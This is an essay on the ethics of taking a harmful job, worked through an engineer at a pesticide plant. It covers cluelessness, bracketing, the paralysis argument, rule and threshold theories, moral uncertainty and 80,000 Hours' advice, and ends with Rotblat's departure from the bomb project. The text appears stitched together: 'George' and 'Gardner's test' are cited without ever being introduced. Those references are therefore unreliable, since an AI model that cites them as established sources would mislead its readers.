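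G. E. Moore and J. J. C. Smart hoped that the effects of an act would die away, like ripples on a pond. In the 2016 article *Cluelessness*, Greaves replies that they grow, because an act changes the identities of more people in each generation. The good and bad effects do not cancel out either. Suppose each later effect of the engineer's commute randomly causes or prevents one illness. After 10,000 such effects, the total will on average be about 80 illnesses away from zero, and after a million, about 800. The two illnesses a year that she expects to prevent at the plant would be small compared with such a total.

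So a consequentialist who judges acts by their actual results can never be much more than 50% confident that one act is better than another. Greaves accepts this, but thinks the problem doesn't extend to expected consequences. For every story in which driving to the plant leads to the birth of a dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which staying at home does. These possibilities cancel out, leaving only the foreseeable illnesses to compare. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless.

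Lenman had already objected that reasoning of this kind relies on a principle of indifference, by which we give two possibilities the same probability when we have no more reason to believe one than the other. The principle can contradict itself. If you know only that someone is about to take a book with a plain cover from a shelf, you get a probability of a half for red by dividing the possibilities into "red" and "not red", but a tenth by listing ten colours. Greaves replies that this shows only that the principle has limits. Doctors have to start from some assumption like it when they interpret a medical trial, and we still follow their advice. Greaves admits that nobody has worked out exactly where the limits lie, but the two stories about the dictator match so closely that giving them different probabilities would be arbitrary.

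Burch-Brown defends consequentialism on statistical grounds in *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014), arguing that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even though we don't know most of what any single act will do. Richard Yetter Chappell argues in his post *consequentialism and cluelessness* that distant consequences would still matter even if nobody could keep track of them, so our ignorance can't refute a theory about what matters. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to accept a job offer.

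### Why a job offer is harder

Greaves thinks a different kind of ignorance, complex cluelessness, is a real problem. In these cases, we have some reasons to think that the unforeseen effects of one option will tend to be much better, other reasons to think they will tend to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. The main example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Charity evaluators count the young children whose lives the nets save. But saving children also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would do good and that it would do harm. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't simply cancel them against each other.

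Greaves lists "which job to accept" among the everyday decisions with this structure. The engineer faces simple cluelessness about the effects of her commute and complex cluelessness about the effects of her work. If she runs the plant more cleanly than the next candidate would, the regulator may make her methods compulsory for the whole industry, or the company may use her record to get permission for plants in other valleys. To judge which is more likely, she would need to know about the politics of regulation and the company's plans, and knowing about either would not show her how much weight to give the other. Most careers raise such questions, because people work for decades in organisations that respond to what they do. Someone choosing between two similar desks in the same office may not face them.

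Some invented numbers show how much can depend on this. Suppose licences cap the engineer's trade, so that by accepting she really does spare the village two illnesses a year, or 20 in ten years. Suppose also that her record will lead either to new plants that make 200 more people ill in other valleys or to stricter rules that spare 200 people there. If p is the probability of the new plants, the expected number of illnesses she prevents by accepting is

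20 + 200(1 − p) − 200p = 220 − 400p.

| Probability of new plants | Expected illnesses prevented by accepting |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.55 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −20 |
| 0.7 | −60 |

### Best guesses and ranges

On the standard view of rational choice, she should settle on a probability and act on it. If her best guess is 0.5, she accepts. Greaves thinks this view may be right, and it always gives an answer. But an equally sensible engineer could guess 0.6 and refuse, and neither could show that the other had made a mistake. She can't appeal to indifference either, since inconclusive arguments on both sides are no reason to settle on exactly 0.5.

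She could admit that her evidence supports any probability from 0.4 to 0.7 instead of choosing one number. Accepting then prevents 60 illnesses at one end of the range and causes 60 at the other. Greaves considers three rules. A liberal rule permits any option unless some other option is better at every probability in the range, so she may accept or decline. A restrictive rule permits an option only if no other option is better at any probability in the range, so she does wrong either way. Under the third rule, there is no fact about whether she may accept.

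Greaves prefers the third rule because it best explains why these decisions feel so uncomfortable. When two options are equally good, most of us just pick one, unlike the donkey in an old philosophical story that starves because it can't choose. The engineer's two options aren't equally good, though. If they were, sparing five more villagers would decide between them. Here it only moves the range from between −60 and 60 to between −55 and 65, and she still can't tell which option is better.

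Greaves points out that people choose degree courses and decide whether to have children on inconclusive evidence, and that we would worry about someone who could never decide. Most people learn to live with some arbitrariness, and the engineer can reasonably do the same despite her discomfort. But she shouldn't then tell the villagers that her calculations showed she had to take the job.

### Setting the rest aside

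Many people would advise her to think only about the village. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) turns this advice into a theory. It represents uncertainty by a range of probabilities and sets aside, or brackets, the people for whom the range doesn't settle which option is better. The villagers do better if the engineer accepts, whatever the value of p. For the people in other valleys, accepting is better if p is 0.4 and worse if it is 0.7. So she brackets them and accepts the job for the sake of the 20 villagers she can spare.

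The simplest version, which Kollin and colleagues call bottom-up bracketing, considers the people affected one at a time. It sometimes leads to very bad choices. Suppose one option gives Ana 1 unit of benefit and gives 10 units to either Ben or Carl. A second option gives Ana nothing and gives 20 units to whichever man would get nothing under the first. Nobody has any idea which man that is. The second option is certain to do more good, 20 units instead of 11. But it isn't clearly better for either Ben or Carl, so under bottom-up bracketing we bracket both men and choose the first option for the sake of Ana's 1 unit.

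Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer a top-down version, which uses the largest groups of people for whom the comparison is clear. Ana, Ben and Carl as a group clearly do better under the second option, so this version recommends it. Its recommendation for the engineer stays the same as before if she treats everyone in the other valleys as a single group. Both versions can rank three options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, and someone who made a series of trades on such rankings could lose value and get nothing in return. To prevent this, Kollin and colleagues propose that she first consider the whole series, discard any plan that involves a clearly worse choice, and only then bracket. They aren't sure this is the best remedy.

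A more serious difficulty for someone choosing a job is how to divide up the people and times her work affects. Kollin and colleagues allow the units to be short episodes in people's lives, or regions of space and time. Suppose the uncertain later effects fell on the engineer's own village. If she treated the village's whole future as one unit, she would get no verdict. If she treated each decade separately, she would bracket the later ones and accept the job. The advice shouldn't depend on this choice unless there is a good reason to prefer one division over the other.

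Bracketing also favours careers with near and visible results. People usually know more about the near future, and Kollin and colleagues stress that attempts to improve the distant future can backfire. For example, research on new germs may help prevent a pandemic or help someone build a biological weapon. A doctor who can't tell which is more likely would have a reason to stay in her clinic, even if the research might save far more people.

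### Ignorance that other people could cure

The engineer may fail to foresee an effect that others could have told her about. In the 1980s, many American states required police to make an arrest when they answered a domestic abuse call. According to du Buisson, researchers later found that this had reduced violence against white women and increased violence against women of colour. Most of the feminists who had campaigned for the policy were white. Privileged people often can't see how their decisions affect people with less power, and du Buisson calls the resulting damage standpoint harm.

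To estimate the standpoint harm of a career, du Buisson multiplies its likely severity by the number of people the career affects. A wealthy, well-connected person should therefore hesitate to accept an offer to become Britain's health minister. If an equally able candidate who better understands disadvantaged people would take the post, she should let that person have it. She could also work as the new minister's secretary and learn. But if her rivals are just as ignorant and less well-meaning, she should accept, then do what she can to bring in people who know more. If avoiding the harm would burden her about as much as the harm would burden its victims, du Buisson thinks she should bear the burden, because she has had unearned advantages all her life.

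The advice to learn from the people affected is sound, and the engineer can follow it by talking to the villagers before she decides. But the formula leaves out benefits. Anyone who relied on it alone would conclude that she should look for a job that affected nobody, however much good she might do elsewhere. Du Buisson doesn't draw that conclusion, and expects people to combine the formula with the aim of doing good. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that ordinary deontologists will find the conclusion much harder to avoid.

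### The Paralysis Argument

Their argument, which a philosophy journal published in 2021, concludes that a deontologist should do as little as possible with her life. Southan's *Summary* divides it into six assumptions:

1. Doing harm is worse than allowing an equal harm.
2. Our reasons against doing harm are stronger than our reasons for producing an equal benefit.
3. Producing a benefit is no better than allowing someone to receive it.
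4. The indirect effects of an act matter far more, in total, than its immediate effects.
5. We have no reason to expect the indirect effects of everyday acts to do much more good than harm.
6. Someone who stays still allows the future to happen and doesn't bring it about.

Most deontologists hold the first assumption, and Shelly Kagan argued that they need the second as well. In Philippa Foot's example, a driver can rescue five people from the tide in time only by running over someone on the path. Most people think she must stop. The first assumption doesn't explain why, because if she drove on, she would actively save five people as well as actively kill one.

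MacAskill and Mogensen defend the third assumption with an example. You have a vial of medicine, and you can either use it to save one person or let somebody else use it to save five people you can't reach. Clearly you should hand it over. But if doing good yourself were better than allowing it by as much as killing is worse than letting die, you would have to keep the vial.

MacAskill and Mogensen also imagine a box containing a pair of enchanted dice. If you shake the box, you gain a dollar, but you will also either save someone's life or kill someone, and you have no idea which is more likely. A deontologist would surely leave the box alone. They think driving to the supermarket is much the same, except that you get groceries instead of a dollar.

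Suppose that 100 harms and 100 equally large benefits will follow indirectly from the engineer's career, and that there would be just as many of each if she never left the house. Suppose also that harm she does counts double. Going to work then scores

100 − (2 × 100) = −100.

Staying at home scores 100 − 100 = 0, because she only allows those harms. The 20 illnesses she can foresee preventing raise the score for work to −80, still below staying at home. To break even, she would need 100 such benefits in total. Double is also a low weight, since anyone who refuses to run over one person to save five must count harm she does more than five times as heavily as harm she allows.

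MacAskill and Mogensen use this advice to show that assumptions most deontologists accept have an absurd result. They don't want anyone to follow it, though they mention the Jain ideal of fasting to death without moving, so as to harm no living thing. Buying a remote shelter and staying busy inside it wouldn't help, because the engineer would have to drive there and stock it first.

### Unforeseeable effects and other people's choices

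Deontologists may answer that effects nobody could foresee don't count. Lenman thought that a conscientious person should ordinarily ignore them. MacAskill and Mogensen ask how improbable an effect must be before she may ignore it. Suppose she may ignore a risk of killing one person if its probability is just below some threshold. She is about to press a button that carries such a risk when she learns that it might, with the same low probability, kill a million people. She has to think again, so no single probability threshold can separate the risks that count from those that don't.

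This is a good argument against a fixed threshold. But pressing the button endangers people who would otherwise have been safe, whereas the engineer's commute is as likely to save any given person as to kill them. A deontologist could therefore ignore the commute and still worry about the button.

Another objection is that most of the harm comes about through other people's free choices. On this view, if a man who exists because of the engineer's commute drives drunk in 2090, he does the harm, not the engineer. MacAskill and Mogensen reply with the example of an arms trader who could sell weapons to a brutal dictator. The trader should refuse, even though the dictator would do the killing and a competitor would make the sale if the trader didn't. They conclude that we can do harm, in the sense that matters morally, through what other people choose to do.

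The arms trader case is a poor guide to the drunk driver case, though. On accounts of complicity, the sale is wrong because the trader knowingly contributes to the killings. The engineer doesn't know that the drunk driver will exist, and her commute doesn't make drunk driving more common.

Some theories say that a person does harm only if every link in the chain leading to it is of the right kind. In a long and tangled chain, at least one link probably isn't. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with the example of a magician's box full of unknown machinery. The magician tells you that if you press the button on top, a person in the front row will die. If you press it, you plainly kill that person, no matter how many millions of parts the machine has. But in this example you know what will happen and are ignorant only of how, whereas the engineer doesn't know what will happen either.

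MacAskill and Mogensen point out that even if the engineer can't harm people who wouldn't have existed without her, a driver who exists because of her can hit someone who would have existed anyway. They expect it to take hundreds or thousands of years before there are no such people left.

MacAskill and Mogensen are least confident about the sixth assumption. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you lie there until she suffocates, you don't merely let her die. Jobs produce many similar cases. An engineer who sat motionless on her shift while a tank overflowed could hardly claim that she had only allowed the spill. They suspect that if the argument doesn't require stillness, it requires something almost as unattractive, such as a life without plans or intentions.

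### Four ways out

In *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023), Unruh proposes a limit on the first assumption. Doing harm is no worse than allowing it if the action, judged beforehand, doesn't increase anyone's risk of harm. The commute doesn't increase anyone's risk, so the harms that follow from it no longer count double, and going to work scores 0, the same as staying at home. The 20 illnesses that the engineer can foresee preventing are then enough reason for her to go to work.

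MacAskill and Mogensen had considered a similar idea and rejected it because of a hypothetical case in which a town can buy an ambulance with automatic brakes. The ambulance runs over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a larger number of patients on board. Everyone in town is equally likely to be a patient or a pedestrian, so buying it makes everyone safer. They think it would still be wrong for the town to buy it. This intuition seems less secure than the one about the jeep, since most people accept vaccination programmes that kill a few people and save many more, provided nobody can tell beforehand who will die.

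Chappell, in *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), reports David O'Brien's suggestion that deontologists could rely on the doctrine of double effect. The engineer doesn't intend any of the distant crashes or use them as a means. If constraints cover only intended harms, she may drive to work. But she doesn't intend the villagers' illnesses either, so nothing would forbid her to poison ten people if enough good came of it. She might well have to accept if the next candidate would poison 12. Chappell recognizes the general problem, and suspects that deontologists object to harms mainly when they can picture the victim. If so, he argues, that casts doubt on the constraints themselves, since being easy to picture doesn't make a harm worse.

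A post on an effective altruism forum, *deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, points out that the paralysis argument works only if deontologists weight harm heavily enough to outweigh the benefits of an ordinary act. The ratio of good to harm in a typical life is far from obvious, and the post takes seriously the possibility that the benefits vastly exceed the harms. It also argues that such a heavy weighting would make having children wrong, a conclusion few deontologists have reached despite generations of thought about the question.

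The table below keeps the double weight for harms that the engineer does and changes the number of benefits.

| Benefits for every 100 harms | Score for going to work | Score for staying at home |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −100 | 0 |
| 200 | 0 | 100 |
| 300 | 100 | 200 |

With three benefits for every harm, going to work scores well, but staying at home still scores 100 points higher, because the engineer then allows the same benefits without doing the harms. So the reply succeeds only if she may choose any option with a good enough score, not just the best one. Many deontologists think this is permissible.

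The forum post's better suggestion is that you can affect a harmful event without causing the harm. Suppose you cut off a driver called Eric in traffic, not knowing that he is on his way to rob a bank. He arrives a few minutes later, and the robbery goes a little differently, but you haven't harmed its victims. Similarly, the couple whom the engineer delayed were going to have a child anyway, and that child's life would have included much the same mixture of good and harm. The comparison isn't perfect, because the commute changes who gets hurt. But hardly anyone would blame you if your delay meant that different customers were in the bank.

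MacAskill and Mogensen themselves recommend a much more demanding way out. A deontologist can accept harms if the benefits are large enough, so she could devote her life to improving the very long-term future, for instance by reducing the risk of human extinction. That would rule out almost every ordinary job, though they note that consequentialists who care about future people face the same demand. According to the forum post, however, anything that prolongs humanity's future also makes vast future suffering more likely, and someone who gives harm extra weight should find that risk unacceptable. A deontologist who gives harm double weight could take the risk if she expected at least twice as much extra good as extra suffering. But her forecast would then have to cover millions of years, and she would again face complex cluelessness.

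### What each account needs to add

A consequentialist needs a rule for choices where different reasonable probabilities favor different options. She must adopt it before looking at the offer, since otherwise she can pick whichever rule lets her take the job. She should also find out what she can. If the company told the engineer enough about its plans to narrow the range from 0.4–0.7 to 0.4–0.5, accepting would be better throughout the range, and she wouldn't need to bracket anyone.

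A deontologist needs to say which harms count as the worker's own. Unruh's test is promising, because it lets the engineer ignore her commute but not the river. But to apply the test, she has to know what to compare her conduct with. If she compares accepting the job with refusing it, each villager's yearly risk falls from 4% under the next candidate to about 3.3% under her. Accepting then raises nobody's risk, so the constraint doesn't apply. In a trade without a cap on posts, her refusal might reduce the pollution, and the constraint would apply again, so on this comparison her duty not to poison people would depend on the labour market.

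She could instead compare her own run-off with no run-off. She then raises each villager's risk from zero to 3.3%, even if someone else would have taken the job, while her commute still raises nobody's risk. This fits what most deontologists believe about the plant, but they would still have to explain why she should ignore the next candidate's run-off when she can foresee it as clearly as her own.

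## Rules and thresholds that draw on both accounts

A rule against poisoning people may work best if nobody can excuse breaking it by saying that another candidate would do worse. If so, the engineer has a consequentialist reason to act like a deontologist and ignore the run-off the next candidate would cause. Many philosophers seem to accept parts of both accounts. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey that 1,785 philosophers completed. Of those who answered, 63.4% thought one ought to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one, but only 22.0% thought one ought to push a man off a bridge to save five.

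### Deciding by rules

Even people who judge acts by their consequences have good reasons not to calculate them every time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* lists four. People often don't know the consequences, finding out may take more effort than the decision is worth, and they make mistakes, especially when they are biased or in a hurry. The fourth reason, which is more controversial, is that trust might break down if everyone knew that others would lie or steal whenever they calculated that it would have better consequences.

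Most consequentialists therefore recommend deciding by familiar rules, such as keeping promises and not harming innocent people. R. M. Hare developed this idea in *Moral Thinking* (1981) by distinguishing two levels of thought. At the intuitive level, we follow rules without working out the consequences. At the critical level, we use consequences to choose the rules and to settle conflicts between them. Someone choosing a rule about harmful jobs would consider replacement workers, wages and imitators, so the engineer needn't forecast them again for each offer.

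For Hare, though, consequences still determine which acts are right. Suppose licences limit how many people can work in the engineer's trade, and she follows a good rule by turning the plant down. If two more people fall ill each year as a result, she did the wrong thing, although she decided in the right way. Some consequentialists would blame her if doing so did enough good, even though she followed their own advice. It seems more sensible to blame people only for breaking the rules they should use to decide.

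### Hooker's ideal code

Brad Hooker avoids this gap by letting rules determine which acts are wrong. On his rule consequentialism, an act is wrong if the best code of rules forbids it. The best code is the one with the greatest expected value if the overwhelming majority of each new generation internalised it, making it part of their conscience (quoted in Woollard, 2022, *Hooker's rule consequentialism, disasters, demandingness and arbitrary distinctions*). Value here means well-being, with some priority for the worst off. Hooker suggests a majority of about 90%, which leaves some people who reject the code, so it needs rules about punishment.

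The burden of teaching a code counts too. Suppose a demanding code would do five more units of good than a simple one once people had accepted it, but teaching it would take away seven units, compared with one for the simple code. The simple code would then do one more unit of good overall.

If nine in ten engineers refused to do work that poisons people, the company would struggle to find a replacement and might have to fit a filter. A code that forbade such work could therefore do a great deal of good. But the real engineer lives among people who haven't internalised the code. If the engineer refuses, the next candidate will take the job, and the good the code would do in a better society won't help the two extra villagers who fall ill.

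Hooker's code includes a rule to prevent disasters, even by breaking other rules. His theory therefore doesn't require obedience whatever the consequences, but the disaster rule applies only when far more is at stake than two illnesses a year. Christopher Woodard thinks that a rule against stealing identifies a reason for acting, whereas the disaster rule specifies when the reason to prevent harm outweighs the others. Nobody can say exactly when that happens, though Woollard argues that this vagueness doesn't weaken the theory.

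Critics have also called it incoherent to choose rules for their good consequences and then follow them when breaking them would do more good. Hooker answers that a rule consequentialist need not aim above all at producing the most good. She may care more about acting in ways she can defend impartially, and think that his theory best explains which rules are impartially defensible. This answer works for someone who accepts the theory because it fits her other moral beliefs, but it is much less convincing from someone who accepted it because she thought only consequences mattered.

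### What if everyone did it?

*What would happen if everybody acted like me*, an early essay on the puzzle, imagines a man who argues that he shouldn't have to pay income tax because he would miss the money and society wouldn't. The obvious reply is to ask what would happen if everyone stopped paying. But his refusal won't make everyone else refuse, so it's unclear why the answer should matter to him.

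Glover considers the same reply to his weapons scientist. If every scientist worked on chemical weapons, the results would be terrible, but that describes his choice very loosely. David Lyons argued that a utilitarian has to include every feature that affects the consequences, so the question becomes what would happen if all qualified biologists took such jobs whenever an equally qualified person would otherwise take them. The answer is the same as for one biologist, so asking about everyone adds nothing.

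A looser description gives a different answer, but it is hard to justify choosing one description over another. Pomona College gives the example of a lie, which could also be described as a lie to prevent a murder or a lie to protect one's privacy. Gertrude Ezorsky and J. H. Sobel proposed limits on how much of other people's behaviour the description may include. Glover objects that leaving out other people's behaviour can lead to much worse results. A country in a nuclear stand-off might disarm because the world would be safer if every country did, and then be destroyed because no other country had. He thinks such a choice would be noble but not consequentialist.

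Kant's version of the question deals better with the problem of description. He asked whether a person could will that everyone act on her maxim, the principle she acts on. The engineer's maxim might be to poison people for a good salary, or to take the job only to keep out someone worse. She can't choose whichever is more attractive. If she would want the job however careful the next candidate was, she fails Gardner's test and isn't acting on the second maxim.

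### Choosing for people who think alike

Now suppose the plant employs two engineers, a woman and a man, who are each deciding whether to resign. If only one leaves, the company hires someone more careless. If both leave, it has to install a filter. The table shows how many people fall ill each year in each case.

| | He stays | He resigns |
|---|---|---|
| She stays | 20 | 22 |
| She resigns | 22 | 0 |

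If both engineers stay, 20 people fall ill who didn't need to, yet neither engineer could have done better alone. Donald Regan's book *Utilitarianism and Cooperation* separates the question of whether a group of successful act utilitarians can get the best result open to the group from the question of whether they are certain to get it. These two engineers can, since each also does the best thing available if both resign. But they may both stay, and then 20 people fall ill.

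The obvious remedy is to talk to each other. If they can't, she might reason that he has the same facts and scruples as she does, so he will probably make the same decision. She would then be choosing between 20 illnesses and none. Suppose he decides as she does with probability c, and otherwise stays. Staying leads to 20 illnesses, and resigning to an expected 22(1 − c), so she should resign if c is above 1/11, or about 9%.

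Many philosophers would reject this calculation because her decision doesn't cause his. If he is going to stay whatever she does, her resignation adds two illnesses. Philosophers disagree in the same way about Newcomb's problem, in which you may take a closed box or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if the prediction was that you would take it alone, and nothing if the prediction was that you would take both. Whatever is in the closed box, taking both gets you $1,000 more than taking it alone, but people who take only the closed box tend to end up much richer. In Bourget and Chalmers's survey, 31.2% of respondents would take one box and 39.0% would take both.

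This kind of reasoning depends less on wording than asking what would happen if everyone did it does, because who thinks like the engineer is a question of fact. Unlike setting an example, it also doesn't require anyone to hear about her choice. But it helps little with her original job offer. The next candidate would cause 12 illnesses because he is less careful than she is, so she has no reason to think he would refuse on the same grounds.

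### When duties give way

Deontologists can also take consequences into account. A threshold deontologist thinks that a constraint holds until breaking it would prevent something sufficiently terrible. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone may not torture an innocent person to save two lives but may do so to save a thousand, if the threshold lies between those numbers. Some threshold deontologists use a sliding scale, with a higher threshold for worse wrongs, so stepping on a baby takes much more to justify than stepping on a snail.

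The engineer can then ignore the next candidate's 12 illnesses but not 12,000. Second-order effects make no difference to her duty in most jobs, but they determine it in a few. If the threshold also limits her freedom to live her own life, as some deontologists think, she could be obliged to take a job that would otherwise be wrong to accept.

It is hard to say why the threshold should be a thousand lives and not 900 or 2,000. According to Michael Moore's *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), Larry Alexander worries that deontologists add thresholds only to escape counterexamples, and that the thresholds have nothing to do with the rest of their theory. Thresholds also have odd implications. If the number of people in danger is one short of the threshold, it might be permissible to pull another person into danger, because killing an innocent person to save them all would then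 be allowed.

A vague threshold isn't necessarily a bad one, since people can recognize a heap without knowing how many grains make one. The part of Alexander's objection that is harder to answer is why numbers should begin to matter at the threshold if they didn't before. A deontologist could reply that they always mattered but the constraint outweighed them. With a sliding scale, however, this may amount to a consequentialism that gives extra weight to what a person does herself. Hooker's disaster rule is just as vague, but he can explain why it exists, because at some point preventing the disaster does more good than having a rule people can rely on.

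### Not knowing which account is right

Most people who have read this far into the dispute should probably be unsure who is right, because professional philosophers are divided. In Bourget and Chalmers's 2020 survey, 32.1% accepted or leaned towards deontology, 30.6% consequentialism and 37.0% virtue ethics, which starts from good character. Some chose more than one view; 19.7% chose only deontology, 21.4% only consequentialism and 25.0% only virtue ethics. Bourget and Chalmers don't claim that such figures show which view is true.

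One proposal is to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. Suppose the engineer's trade is capped, so that accepting prevents two illnesses a year if consequentialism is true. If deontology is true, suppose that accepting is as bad as causing ten illnesses. With a probability p that consequentialism is true, she should accept only if

2p > 10(1 − p),

which means that p must be above five sixths. She could be fairly confident in consequentialism and still have to refuse.

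The figure of ten is the weakness, because the two accounts have no common unit. A deontologist who thinks the constraint is absolute might say that no number of illnesses is equivalent to breaking it. If the engineer treated breaking it as infinitely bad, even a tiny chance that the deontologist was right would determine the decision.

### 80,000 Hours' procedure

The most detailed attempt to turn these ideas into career advice comes from 80,000 Hours. Its current guide advises against taking a job for the greater good if the work directly causes significant harm, and gives five reasons:

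- The work may violate people's rights.
- It may have hidden costs, such as damage to the worker's character or reputation.
- She is probably too optimistic about the benefits. An unusually high estimate is often partly a mistake, and people deceive themselves when they stand to gain.
- She may be wrong about morality, and people with other moral views may stop cooperating with her.
- There is often a harmless job that is nearly as good.

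The guide then distinguishes four situations, which it illustrates with people who take a job in order to donate:

| Situation | Comparison | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| The job does more harm than good | Killing three people to save one | Refuse |
| It does more good than harm but may break a moral rule | Taking one person's organs to save five | Refuse |
| It does more good than harm, and the harm is permissible | Lying to save three lives | Perhaps accept |
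| It does no harm overall | Saving three lives when you could have saved four | Perhaps accept |

The hard part is telling a permissible harm from an impermissible one. 80,000 Hours' rough impression is that many philosophers would permit a serious harm if the benefits were 100 times as large. More consequentialist people might accept ten times, and more deontological people might want over 1,000. If the harm is only a side effect, two to five times may be enough. The procedure has three steps:

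1. Refuse if the harms, including hidden ones, are at least as large as the benefits.
2. If you are highly confident that the benefits are at least 100 times as large (or 10 to 1,000, depending on your moral views), they plausibly outweigh the other moral objections.
3. For anything in between, ask whether you would use harm as a means, whether the people harmed have not consented, and whether the arrangement is exploitative or unjust. If any answer is yes, it is probably best to refuse.

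The guide's main example is someone who earns $200,000 a year in finance and gives $50,000 to charity. It counts a dollar given to a random American as one unit of good. Based on 2016 charity evaluations, a dollar spent on malaria nets is worth about 80 units, so the donations do as much good as $4 million given to Americans, or about seven lives saved a year. A rough estimate puts the harm done by a typical finance worker at 30% of salary, which the guide gives as about $70,000 (30% of $200,000 would be $60,000). The benefits are then about 57 times the harms. The guide separately estimates $42,000 of harm from jobs that make a financial crisis more likely. Including that harm lowers the ratio to about 36, though it may count some damage twice.

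Neither figure reaches 100, so the answer depends on the third step. Hedge funds mostly win money from investors who know the risks, which 80,000 Hours compares to beating a friend at poker. Selling people mortgages while hiding the risk that they won't be able to repay them is deceptive, and donations don't excuse it.

### The pesticide plant, step by step

The engineer has to decide what counts as harm before she can use the procedure. 80,000 Hours thinks its estimate for finance is probably too high, partly because it doesn't fully allow for replacement. If she allows for replacement in a capped trade, her work does no harm overall and prevents two illnesses a year. That puts her in the fourth situation, so she may accept.

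If she counts the illnesses she would cause herself, as a deontologist would, the harm is ten illnesses and the benefit is the 12 she prevents, a ratio of 1.2 to 1. She passes the first step but falls far short of 100. At the third step, she isn't using harm as a means, but the villagers haven't consented, and they suffer so that the company can profit. She should probably refuse. The ratio would reach two only if the next candidate would make 20 people ill, and 100 only if that candidate would make 1,000 ill, which is more than the village's population of 300.

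In an ordinary trade, where her refusal removes a third of a post, refusing leaves only eight illnesses. The ratio is then 0.8 to 1, and she fails at the first step.

Suppose she also gives $50,000 a year to buy malaria nets. If a death is as bad as ten illnesses, the seven lives are worth 70 illnesses, and the benefits in the capped trade rise to 82 against ten. That ratio of about eight is more than the guide's rule of thumb requires for a side effect, but she still fails the question about consent. Consent seems the better test here, because the people who receive the nets don't live in the village. She could avoid the conflict by looking for a job with a similar salary at a cleaner company.

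Schultz's test for types of job doesn't use ratios. He thinks a job is clearly immoral if it harms people, requires intentional deception and plays a key role in a troubling industry. The engineer's job harms people and may well play a key role, but it requires deception only if she has to hide the measurements. So his test doesn't clearly condemn the job, however many people fall ill.

### Exceptions and secrets

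Critics have long argued that any rule justified by its consequences must reduce to case-by-case calculation. If a rule against taking harmful jobs does good, they reason, it would do more good with an exception for people who take such a job to keep out someone worse. A code with every useful exception added would require exactly what act consequentialism requires.

Hooker replies that people have to learn the rules and live by them. A long list of exceptions is hard to teach, tempts people to find one that suits them, and makes everyone else less secure. In Danzer and Holzmann's survey, a single sentence of the replacement excuse swayed some people, which shows that the temptation is real. An exception is safer if it is harder to abuse, so the code might let the engineer take the job if an independent inspector with nothing to gain agreed that the next candidate would be worse.

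Act consequentialists who merely recommend rules have a different problem, because they think some people would do right to break the rules, but things might go badly if everyone knew this. Glover accepts that when an act really makes no difference, this fact should sometimes be kept quiet. Henry Sidgwick went further, writing in a passage that Pomona College reproduces that the doctrine that "esoteric morality is expedient should itself be kept esoteric". Cholbi (2020), in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, calls a moral theory esoteric if its own truth would give some people sufficient reason not to believe it and rely on it.

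Williams called Sidgwick's view "Government House" utilitarianism, after the residences of colonial governors, because a ruling elite would act on principles that it hid from the people it ruled. De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, arguing that consequentialism seems to imply that it is sometimes right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly. As Hooker notes in *Publicity in morality*, they also accept strong consequentialist reasons for openness in most circumstances.

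Voiron and Puumala (2025) suggest in *Climate Esoteric Morality and the Problem of Inconsequentialism* that consequentialists who think one person's emissions do no harm should still publicly defend a duty to cut them, because many people acting on that duty could make a difference. They admit that this might permit someone to urge everyone to cut emissions and then secretly fly to a distant island. They reply to Williams that a practice can be publicly justified even if its details are secret, as with intelligence agencies.

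An engineer who followed this advice would urge her classmates to refuse the plant job while quietly taking it herself. She couldn't then explain her reasons to the villagers or ask for their consent, and nobody could check her forecast of 12 illnesses. These are serious problems even for a consequentialist, since the engineer's case for taking the job rests on that forecast.

A consequentialist can say publicly, and apply to herself, the view that some people do good by taking harmful jobs but hardly anyone with a salary at stake can tell whether she is one of them. In the rare case of an engineer who really can tell that she is, Hare would have to say that she does right to accept the job, while Hooker would tell her to refuse unless the difference her refusal made was large enough to count as a disaster.

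## Real decisions to take or leave a job

In 1985 the physicist Joseph Rotblat explained why he had left the atomic bomb project 40 years earlier. By then he knew what the project had led to. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published his reasons for joining the AI company Anthropic, and the AI researcher Jacob Coxon published his reasons for leaving it. Both wrote at the time of their decisions, before they could know the results. All three argued partly from consequences and partly from what they were willing to take part in.

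### Rotblat and the German bomb

Rotblat was a Polish physicist who worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the atomic bomb. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* quotes him as calling the idea of using his knowledge for such a weapon "abhorrent". He helped build it because he feared that Germany would get one first, and thought an Allied bomb would deter Hitler from using his. His position was much like George's, except that his rival was Nazi Germany.

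*Rotblat Account*, an extract from Rotblat's 1985 essay "Leaving the Bomb Project", describes how this reason ceased to apply. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting the Germans, and Rotblat felt that he was betraying an ally. The physicist Niels Bohr also told him that he feared an arms race between East and West. By the end of the year it was clear that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. Rotblat asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

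He had doubted much earlier whether he should be there. In remarks quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he says he stayed, unhappily, because he couldn't be sure that the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. A consequentialist would recognise this reasoning, since even a small chance that Hitler alone would have the bomb could justify the work, though little justification remained once that chance had almost gone. A deontologist of Ross's kind can give nearly the same account, that an emergency outweighed the duty not to help build such a weapon, and that the duty regained its force when the emergency ended. Rotblat also passes Gardner's test for people who say they are keeping out someone worse, because he withdrew when there was no longer anyone to keep out.

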